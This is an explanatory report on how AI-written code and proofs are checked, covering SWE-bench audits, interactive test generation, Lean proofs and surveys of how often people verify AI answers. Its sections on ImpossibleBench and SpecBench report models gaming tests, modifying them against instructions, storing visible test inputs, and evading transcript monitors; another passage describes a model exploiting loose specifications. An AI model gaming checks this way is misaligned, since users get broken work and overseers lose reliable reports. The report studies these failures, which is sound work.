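Several groups have run stricter checks on patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests for each project, whereas the benchmark runs only the tests in files that the original fix changed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) first generated tests for lines that the existing tests didn't run, then had a model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch the ones that still passed. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had a model search for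 any input on which a patch by Claude Opus 4.8 behaved differently from the original fix.

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, whether they would accept the patches.

| Study | Stricter check | Share of passing patches that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | All existing developer tests | 7.8% |
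| Yu and colleagues | New tests aimed at gaps | 19.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Search for any difference from the original fix | 31.5% |
| METR | Review by maintainers | About half |

The shares rise partly because each check is stricter than the last. Failing an existing developer test is strong evidence that a patch broke something. One of the new tests in *SWE-ABS* exposed an equally clear mistake. A database tool needed passwords as text, but the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they left out the step that converts other values to text. With the stronger tests, the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. But a model wrote the new tests with the original fix in view, so some may have rejected valid alternatives, although Yu and colleagues included a step to loosen such tests.

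A difference from the original fix is weaker evidence, because the problem report may leave several behaviours unspecified. *SWE-PROOF* also reports that 26.8% of passing patches failed its audit, but this figure is the fall in the overall score in percentage points, from 85.0% to 58.2% of all 500 tasks. Of the 425 patches that passed the tests, 134 (31.5%) failed the audit.

The maintainers judged more than correctness. They reviewed 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers are also inconsistent. They accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had adopted, and METR's estimate of one half allows for this. Unlike human contributors, the models had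 no chance to respond to criticism, so the result shows little about what they could achieve with feedback. It does show that a patch that passes all its tests often needs more work.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one problem. OpenAI found many more bad tests because it examined problems that models kept failing. On a typical task in this benchmark, the tests probably wrongly accept a patch more often than they wrongly reject one.

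### Code written to satisfy the tests

A model can also pass tests without doing the task, by altering the tests or by writing code that gives the expected results only on the tested cases. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often this happens by changing tests to contradict the task description, for example by requiring 3 where the description implied 2. They told the models to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests, so any pass broke the instructions.

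On SWE-bench tasks where one value in the tests was changed to contradict the task description, GPT-5 passed the tests, and so violated the description, 76% of the time. When the tests also contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the time. On short programming puzzles with one changed value, it passed only 2.9% of the time. The average rate of cheating in ordinary work would be lower than the SWE-bench rates, because most real tests are correct and a model can pass them honestly. Newer models have also replaced those tested.

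How often models cheated depended heavily on the conditions. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, explicitly allowing it to hand the problem to a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. When Zhong and colleagues had other models read the transcripts, those models caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42 to 65% on the larger tasks.

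A newer measurement uses tasks that an honest programmer can complete. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system core of about 110,000. The agents could run tests of each separate feature. Afterwards the researchers ran hidden tests that combined the features, which the written specification also required. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

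gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the gap was still 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three ways of organising the work. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in project size. But size alone is a poor predictor, accounting for only about a fifth of the variation.

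Zhao and colleagues found deliberate tricks, such as a program that had stored the visible tests' inputs, but the gap also includes unintentional failures to make separate features work together. Their term for the whole gap, "reward hacking", means pursuing the test score while neglecting the real aim, so it is too broad. The distinction matters for judging a model's conduct, but either way the user has a program that fails in use, and the visible tests did not detect the problem.

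When models copy existing answers, their benchmark scores become misleading as a measure of skill, but a correct copied fix is just as useful to a user who needs one that works. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions from training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

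### Tests as questions to the user

Tests are more useful when the user supplies or confirms the expected results. Many people can't describe in full what a program should do but can tell whether an example is right. *Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates this with a request for the elements that two lists share. It is unclear from the request whether an element that occurs twice should appear twice in the result. A user can settle this by rejecting an example with a repeated element.

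Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder around this idea. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests. The tool runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that divides them most evenly. The user says whether the test is right, and the tool removes the candidates that disagree. For each test, the score is:

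smaller group ÷ larger group

The two groups are the candidates that pass the test and those that fail it. If two pass and three fail, the score is 2/3. If all five pass, the score is 0, because no answer from the user could remove any of them. If some candidates for the dose function had used "greater than" and others "greater than or equal to", only a test at exactly 50 kg would separate them, and asking the nurse one question would replace about 3,000 random tests.

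Fifteen programmers, most of them from universities, tried the approach. Each did three tasks, one with each version of the assistant, and had to say which of the suggested programs, if any, was correct.

| Version | Correct judgments | Reported mental load, out of 100 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five suggestions, no tests | 40% | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| User says whether two proposed tests are right | 84% | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
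| User supplies the expected output for two inputs | 64% | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as was the fall in mental load for both versions with tests. The rise to 64% and the differences in time were not significant. The study somewhat favoured the tool because the researchers had picked tests that would remove one or two wrong programs, so participants who answered them correctly also had fewer programs to compare. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had only 15 participants and three short tasks.

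Some participants made mistakes when they had to supply the output themselves. One task asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone shown the answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. After a wrong reply, TiCoder discards the correct program, so a careless user can end up worse off than with no tests.

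Proposed tests are often wrong. In an earlier evaluation, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test the tool proposed matched the intended behaviour in 61% of problems in one benchmark and 73% in another. A user who approved every first test would therefore have approved a wrong one for more than a quarter of the problems in each benchmark.

The 2024 study also used a known correct program in place of a person, so every answer was right. On one benchmark, a single answer about whether a test was correct raised the share of problems GPT-4 solved from 67% to 82%, and four more answers added only two points. Real users would gain less, because they sometimes answer wrongly.

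### When every test passes and the unit is wrong

The dose function can pass its tests at 44, 50 and 70 kg, 3,000 tests at random weights, and the property-based tests, and still receive a weight in the wrong units. This is true even if the tests run every line and each small change to the code makes at least one of them fail. If a colleague connects the function to a record system that stores weights in pounds, the 44 kg patient's weight again arrives as 97, and the function returns 4,000 mg, which is 700 mg too high.

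Every test still passes, because 4,000 mg is the correct answer for a patient who weighs 97 kg. The function itself has no fault, so *p* is zero and more tests would find nothing. TiCoder wouldn't help either, because all the candidate programs would treat 97 the same way, and a nurse asked whether 97 should give 4,000 would correctly say yes.

The mistake is also hard to notice in use. Patients of 50 kg or more correctly get a limit of 4,000 mg whether their weight is given in kilograms or pounds. Lighter patients should get a lower limit, but if their weight is given in pounds, they also get 4,000 mg unless they weigh less than 50 pounds (about 23 kg), which hardly anyone aged 13 or over does.

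A test of the whole path, from the patient's record to the dose on the screen, could catch the mistake. If 2% of the ward's patients weigh less than 50 kg, about 150 randomly chosen records give a 95% chance of including one. Someone would then have to compare the displayed dose with the label and the patient's real weight. Testing one record of a patient known to weigh 44 kg would work just as well. The developer could also make the function require a unit with every weight, so that it rejects 97 entered without one. But someone would first have to realize that the unit matters, and a passing test suite gives them no reason to consider it.

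## Machine-checked proofs from today's models

A proof about the dose function can cover every weight, including those that no test tried. Language models can now write such proofs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and a small program can check them without relying on the model. For mathematics and some software, this comes close to what a proof-carrying answer requires. The weak point is the statement being proved, because models and people still get it wrong and no program can check whether it expresses what the user meant.

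### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Most of the results below use one called Lean. A theorem in Lean has a *statement*, which gives the claim and its assumptions, and a *proof*. *Rtl2lean* (2026) explains that Lean treats the statement as a type and the proof as an object, and accepts the theorem only if the object has that type. Ordinary programming languages do a similar check when they reject text where a number is required.

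People and models usually write short commands called *tactics*, which software turns into the proof object. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), that software and Lean's mathematical library run to millions of lines, any of which could contain a mistake. Such a mistake can't make a false proof pass, because the *kernel*, a program of about 5,000 lines, checks the finished object step by step. The kernel could still have a bug, so important proofs are worth running through a second, independent kernel.

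Every proof also rests on *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and a command lists all those a given theorem depends on. The list exposes some shortcuts. A prover who cannot finish a proof may write `sorry`, which fills the gap with an extra axiom. Another shortcut is to run a long calculation in compiled code instead of checking it in the kernel. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) forbids this because the user would then have to trust the whole compiler.

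### The dose function in Lean

Here is the dose function for weights in whole kilograms, with a theorem about it:

```lean
def maxDailyMg (w : Nat) : Nat :=
  if w ≥ 50 then 4000 else 75 * w

theorem never_above_4000 (w : Nat) : maxDailyMg w ≤ 4000 := by
  unfold maxDailyMg
  split <;> omega
```

The part between `theorem` and `:= by` is the statement that the function returns at most 4,000 for every whole number *w*. The last two lines are the proof.

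1. The tactic `unfold` replaces the function's name with its definition, and `split` creates one case for weights of at least 50 and one for the rest.
2. In the first case the claim is 4,000 ≤ 4,000. In the second, *w* is at most 49, so 75 × *w* is at most 3,675. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic on whole numbers, proves both.
3. Lean builds the proof object, and the kernel checks that it proves this exact statement.
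4. The user asks for the list of axioms and finds none beyond the three standard ones.

If the assistant had typed 60 instead of 50, a patient of 59 kg would get 4,425 mg. The theorem would be false, and no tactic could produce a proof that the kernel accepts. But the earlier mistake of writing "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" gives a 50 kg patient 3,750 mg, which is wrong but below 4,000, so the same proof would pass. The theorem would also hold for a function that returns 2,000 mg for everyone. A second theorem, that the function returns 4,000 at 50 kg, would catch both mistakes. Neither theorem covers a patient of 49.5 kg, because `Nat` allows only whole numbers.

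### Proofs about software

Working software is harder to prove correct than a two-line function, because a change in one place calls code in many others and the request is usually in plain English. Ma and colleagues attached a formal specification, an implementation and a proof to each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. Its specification requires every point to lie inside the computed box. It also requires each of the box's four sides to touch at least one point, which rules out a box that is too large.

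Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the tasks without help and 95.1% when given the correct formal specification, which removed two thirds of the failures. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. The paper also reports audit failure rates of 51% for solved tasks and 92% for unsolved ones. Any mix of those rates would mean that fewer than half passed, so the 56% must come from a different count. The 95.1% also doesn't predict results for ordinary users, because the agent that wrote the correct specifications could see the project's own fix and tests.

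These proofs also do not apply directly to the Python code that runs. They cover a version written in a language that the verifier can process, and they assume that the existing functions it calls behave as described. Ma and colleagues used testing rather than proof to check whether the two versions match. They compared the versions' results on at least 100,000 generated inputs and had models search for differences.

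Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, removed people from most of the work. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, no person reviewed either, and a person read only the specifications. The agents built checkers for *solvers*, programs that security analysts use to decide questions such as whether an attack on a system exists. When a solver finds an attack, anyone can inspect it. When it reports that there is none, it has nothing to show, so Philipp made solvers supply a proof. One of his examples has four conditions:

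1. *x* or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

The proof that no values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four conditions takes two steps. If *x* were false, condition 1 would require *y* to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false, so *x* must be true. But then condition 3 requires *y* to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false. Each step names the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search.

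The new checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries behind the verification of 20 software packages, and two separate checkers accepted 15,662 proofs of another kind. The 20 packages were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's software. The project also found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, several of which reported "no solution" where one existed. Its own checkers stopped every attack in a test with planted defects, but the tools meant to keep the agents from breaking the rules had six gaps, which Philipp later fixed. In an earlier version, swapping two exit commands made a checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and the altered program still passed formal verification.

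### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, which is roughly 156 results if each family counts as one. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported the same percentage on 29 November. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

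Errors came to light within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. Together these are 2.4% of the release. The share with errors is probably higher, since experts had hardly begun to read the manuscripts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that repairs are normal in research mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the majority, which have no Lean proof.

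By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems. Lean also doesn't show whether a result is new. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

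A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that about ten thousand agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two versions. At one point the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the Lean version uses five and so proves a weaker bound. At another, the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments.

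Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written version, because Lean hasn't checked that version.

In a small example of this from the same study, a user supplied a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. When the user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted the proof. The claim is true, but the user's argument is still wrong. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students'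 proofs, has the same weakness. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often it had silently corrected a student's mistake because Lean would not otherwise accept the translation.

In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Outsiders have only the company's word for the result until they can check the proof.

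### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Most users care more about the final theorem than about how the proof reaches it. For them, the danger is a wrong translation of the claim itself. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes a standard theorem as its example, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its limit points, like all the numbers from 0 to 1, ends included.) A faithful version assumes that the set *K* is not empty and states:

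there is an *x* in *K* such that, for every *y* in *K*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)

Leaving out the assumption that the set is nonempty makes the claim false, because an empty set has no *x*. Nobody can prove that version, so someone eventually notices the mistake. Swapping the two halves is more dangerous, because "For every *y* there is an *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)" is trivially true, since *x* can be *y* itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, even though it doesn't show that *f* has a maximum.

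*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make mistakes when translating mathematical statements into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% as faithful. People reviewed every rejection and confirmed a mismatch in 54 statements, or 23.8% of the total. Lean's error messages contributed to the problem by helping the agent produce many more well-formed statements, nearly half of which failed the test for meaning.

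Newer models do much better. With one attempt per statement and GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 itself. A closer review, mostly by other models, attributed only four of the two new models' 54 rejections to translation errors, out of 454 attempts. Some accepted translations are probably wrong as well, since people confirmed 95.7% of the accepted ones they checked from earlier systems. The improvement may not carry over to requests for software, which are usually vaguer than a textbook theorem. Zhang and colleagues also flagged 18 of the 227 textbook statements as false in the original or missing context.

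A model can also exploit a weak statement that someone else wrote. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model by rewarding it when a program verifier accepted its code. Some specifications were so loose that code returning a constant passed, much as a fixed 2,000 mg satisfies the theorem above. One task was to calculate the area of a farm, and its specification included a helper function that already did so. The model called that function instead of writing the calculation, and the verifier correctly accepted the code because it met the specification.

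### Is reading the statement enough?

Supporters of formal proof reply that people need to read only the statement, which is far shorter than the proof. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026), on programs for graphics processors, has 34,034 lines of proof and 2,629 lines of definitions that model the hardware, a ratio of 13 to 1. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents with some human guidance wrote about 28,600 lines of Lean to meet six stated obligations. *Why Lean?* (2026), a personal note, repeats an estimate that 95 to 99% of proofs need no human review, which would reduce what people have to read by a factor of 20 to 100.

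The ratio of lines exaggerates the saving, because a reader has to understand every definition that the statement uses, and only someone who knows graphics processors can tell whether those 2,629 lines describe them correctly. Short statements can also hide large mistakes, as the swapped version of the maximum theorem shows. A statement is empty if its assumptions contradict each other, because Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion. The PTX project guards against this with a second theorem for each program, which shows that the assumptions hold in at least one concrete case.

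Examples help people check a specification, as they do with tests. A pharmacist who can't read Lean can still say that the function should return 4,000 at 50 kg. Philipp had agents look for counterexamples to each specification and keep them as tests, then locked the specification so that the agents writing the code could not weaken it. He acknowledges that "a wrong specification can be frozen" too.

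### Which questions admit a proof

Most questions to an assistant are not about theorems or code. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) aims to prove only that a result follows from given inputs. Proving that an answer is right about the world would require a formal description of the world. In one of his examples, an assistant splits a medical recommendation into separate claims and compares each with the documents it found. The drug's label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the range for the drug, but a score that counts only supporting evidence could still come to 95%. Koomullil's system proves in Lean that it will block an answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight.

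That proof begins with a language model's judgment that the label contradicts the claim. If the model misreads the label, the theorem still holds and the system releases the answer. In a trial on public questions, the system caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over several rounds, and natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. The proof covers the calculation that follows the model's judgments. This is useful when the calculation is complicated, but users usually worry about the judgments.

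Lean cannot establish a historical fact by proof alone. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven prize problems in 2000. Someone could enter an official announcement into Lean as an axiom and derive the year from it. The kernel would accept the proof, but all the doubt about the event would then be in the axiom, which only documents and witnesses can support.

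A medical recommendation combines facts with a judgment about what is worth doing. A program can prove that 3,300 mg is within the label's limit for a 44 kg patient, but whether she should take that much depends on her liver, her other medicines, how bad the pain is and how much risk she accepts. Doctors could write a rule that weighs all of this, and a program could prove that the recommendation follows from the rule, but no proof could settle doctors' disagreements about the rule itself.

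Suppose an assistant gives a 70% chance that a share price will be higher in three months. A program can prove that the 70% follows from a certain model and past prices, but not that the future will resemble the model. If the price falls, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Only a long record of forecasts can show whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Koomullil conjectures, but has not proved, that no system can prove its own confidence scores accurate without outside data of this kind.

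### Will formal proof spread?

People who expect machine-checked proofs to spread point out that they now take less effort. *Why Lean?* argues that AI has made a once laborious method easy just as people need it, because AI can also find security holes quickly and one person may soon direct 20 coding agents at once. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) describes a system that studies existing software, writes specifications and proves theorems with almost no human work. On three projects it produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are stronger evidence than the number of theorems, which doesn't show whether the theorems were worth proving. In mathematics, Lean's public leaderboard lists 264 solved problems for its top system, Axiom Prover, from a set chosen to be hard.

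Doubters can point to *VeriBench* (2026), which tested agents on turning Python programs into Lean with proofs. OpenAI's Codex scored 0.29 and Anthropic's Claude Code 0.22. The benchmark multiplies several measures and takes a root, so one weak measure pulls the whole score down, and a score of 0.29 does not mean that the agent completed 29% of the tasks. For example, three measures of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.03 would give 0.29. A strict score is appropriate, though, because every part of a proof-carrying answer has to hold.

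Bastounis and colleagues raise a more fundamental doubt, arguing that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). This rules out a method that translates every possible text faithfully, but it gives little indication of how often translation fails on ordinary text. The best models now seem to fail rarely on textbook statements.

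Cost also limits where proofs make sense. Koomullil intends his certificates for uses where an error costs about ten times as much as the check, not for creative writing or open-ended answers. The best early candidates are probably small pieces of software that many people rely on, because one careful reading of the theorem can serve every user. A hospital's pharmacists could approve a theorem about the dose function once and require a proof with every later version of the function.

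## How often people check, and whether checking helps them

A proof checker can run automatically, but a link helps only if someone opens it. Researchers have used browsing logs, saved conversations, experiments and surveys to measure how often people check answers. The results range from about 1% to almost 95%, mainly because the studies count different things.

### Clicks on cited sources

The best record of everyday behaviour concerns AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above many search results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in a panel that the Pew Research Center studied in March 2025. The participants had agreed to install tracking software, which recorded 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of their searches produced an overview.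 When a page had an overview, people next clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits.

The true share could be somewhat higher. The researchers matched clicks against only the first three sources of each overview, and they collected the overviews on 10 and 11 April, by which time Google may have changed some of the sources. On a phone, an overview may also show no sources until the user taps "Show more". But some people click on a source to read more about the subject, not because they doubt the summary.

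A person can also check an overview by opening one of the ordinary search results below it. People clicked on such a result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. Overviews appear more often for questions and longer searches, which might need fewer clicks anyway, but the differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the form of the search. Even if every click on a result was an attempt to check the overview, people made no such attempt as their next step in over 90% of visits to pages with an overview.

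The searches behind these visits were probably not all trivial. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in seven countries and found AI summaries for 51% of health queries but only 5% of shopping queries. Chapekis and colleagues did not report clicks by subject, so people may well open sources more often for questions about medicines than for questions about films.

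People also seldom look at sources when asked to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania had 12 students use nine assistants and told them to evaluate the accuracy of each answer, but didn't mention references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but held the cursor over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with assistants whose references were less accurate. The questions included why leaves change colour in autumn, so some students may have recognised a correct answer from school.

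Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ten questions each on any subject. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the website showed them with no links, one link or five. Participants "checked" a link by holding the cursor over its number, which displayed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with links (9.77%). The address can reveal an obviously irrelevant source but not whether the page contains the claim, so the share of answers that anyone checked properly was probably lower.

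### Questions and objections in conversation

Some people check an answer by questioning the assistant. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 user replies to answers containing something a person could check. The replies came from two large collections of conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support ("Where does it say that?") or disputed the answer ("The notice says Monday"). In the rest, the user continued without expressing doubt.

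The 28.7% figure does not measure how often checking succeeds. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that may have made the mistake. If a user finds the right date on the agency's website and moves on without comment, the study counts the answer as accepted. It also leaves out everyone who read an answer and closed the conversation, because it needs a reply to classify. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the cases that a language model had labelled as checking or disputing, but nobody measured how many such cases the model missed.

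Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and information seeking (12.4%) than in writing (5.2%). This makes sense because users can see at once that a technical answer is wrong when a command fails, while someone who asks for a friendlier email has little to verify.

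Users often had no source to open. Almost a third of the answers (31.9%) mentioned research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address in the saved record. Measurement problems explain part of this gap. In a small audit, the program that searched for appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time. The saved records have also lost some links. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers had an address in these records, although Perplexity normally cites several pages per answer. Still, "according to the official label" can reassure a nurse as much as a link to the label would, without giving her a page to check.

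### What people say they do

People report far more checking than appears in the logs. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least monthly (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). That same month, researchers from Google and the Ad Council surveyed 1,503 US adults, including people who had never used AI. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers.

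Other surveys asked narrower questions. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) covers staff who used an internal tool for human resources questions. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) presents a British survey by the polling company Ipsos for an association of online publishers, whose members lose income when readers don't click. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two international surveys, one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne and one by EY.

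| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Monthly chatbot users, US | Verify some answers, but not all | 94.7% |
| Warren and colleagues | The same people | Always verify | 1.4% |
| Kelley and colleagues | US adults who answered a question about checking | Check at least some of the time | About 75% |
| *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* | Users of a workplace tool | Click on sources sometimes or often | 48% |
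| KPMG and University of Melbourne | Employees worldwide | Rely on output without verifying its accuracy | 66% |
| EY | Users of AI | Regularly verify output | Under 33% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users, UK | Would click on at least one media link in an answer | 26% |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. An employee who verified a contract last week but pasted in an unverified summary this morning would count toward both the 94.7% and the 66%. The wording of the questions also affects the figures. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, including talking to a friend about the topic, and a list like this reminds people of things they have done. Kelley and colleagues let people describe their checking in their own words, and a smaller share said they checked at all.

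Perhaps the most informative result is that only 14 people in 1,000 said they always verify, even though a respondent who wanted to look careful could easily have chosen that answer.

### Why surveys and logs disagree

The surveys mostly count people, while the logs count answers or visits. If someone checks a share *q* of answers, each independently of the others, the chance of having checked at least one of *n* answers is:

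1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1% and *n* at 300, this comes to about 95%. So people who open sources for one answer in a hundred could, after each receiving 300 answers from an assistant, truthfully give the responses that Warren and colleagues' survey found.

The experiment by Ding and colleagues shows the same effect in a single dataset. Participants checked 9.77% of the answers with links, but 42.1% of participants checked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to check, about 64% would, by the formula, have checked at least once over ten answers. The lower figure suggests that a minority did most of the checking, much as doubt was concentrated in some of the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied.

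Surveys also include checks that click logs cannot record. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, the most common method was looking up additional information online, which was more common than reviewing the chatbot's sources. Someone who reads an AI Overview and then searches for the same fact in different words has arguably checked it, but Chapekis and colleagues would record only that the person kept searching.

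In the Ipsos survey, 34% of people said they would click on at least one media link in a Google search with an AI Overview. The logs show that people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits. The two studies come from different countries and years, and people have more patience when considering one example in a survey than when trying to get something done. But these differences don't fully explain such a large gap, which suggests that people overestimate how often they would click. The logs are therefore the better guide for a designer who wants to know whether users will open a source.

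### Checking at work

Professionals might be expected to check more, because they have more to lose from a mistake and often know the subject. According to Kelley and colleagues, knowledge workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues (2025) said that they verified output against the sources it referred to or against independent ones, and named lack of time as a barrier. Ryser and colleagues write that over half of employees in the KPMG survey reported mistakes at work caused by relying too much on AI.

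In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, 52% of staff said they never or rarely clicked on the sources in an answer. The paper warns against treating this as a measure of trust. An employee who asks how many days of leave she has may check the answer without clicking on a source, either by recognising the right number or by asking a colleague in human resources.

Some workers lack the knowledge to check even when they have the time. In *Vibe Visualizing*, a separate team (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) had 20 people without training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to analyse data on films or cars. Limited verification was one of the main themes in the 60 sessions. ChatGPT sometimes switched between totals, averages and medians from one session to the next, or described patterns that its chart did not show. The chart was meant to support the written findings, but ChatGPT had made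 both, and the participants lacked the skill to judge the chart. For example, someone who doesn't know that total profit and average profit can rank film genres differently has no reason to ask which one the bars represent.

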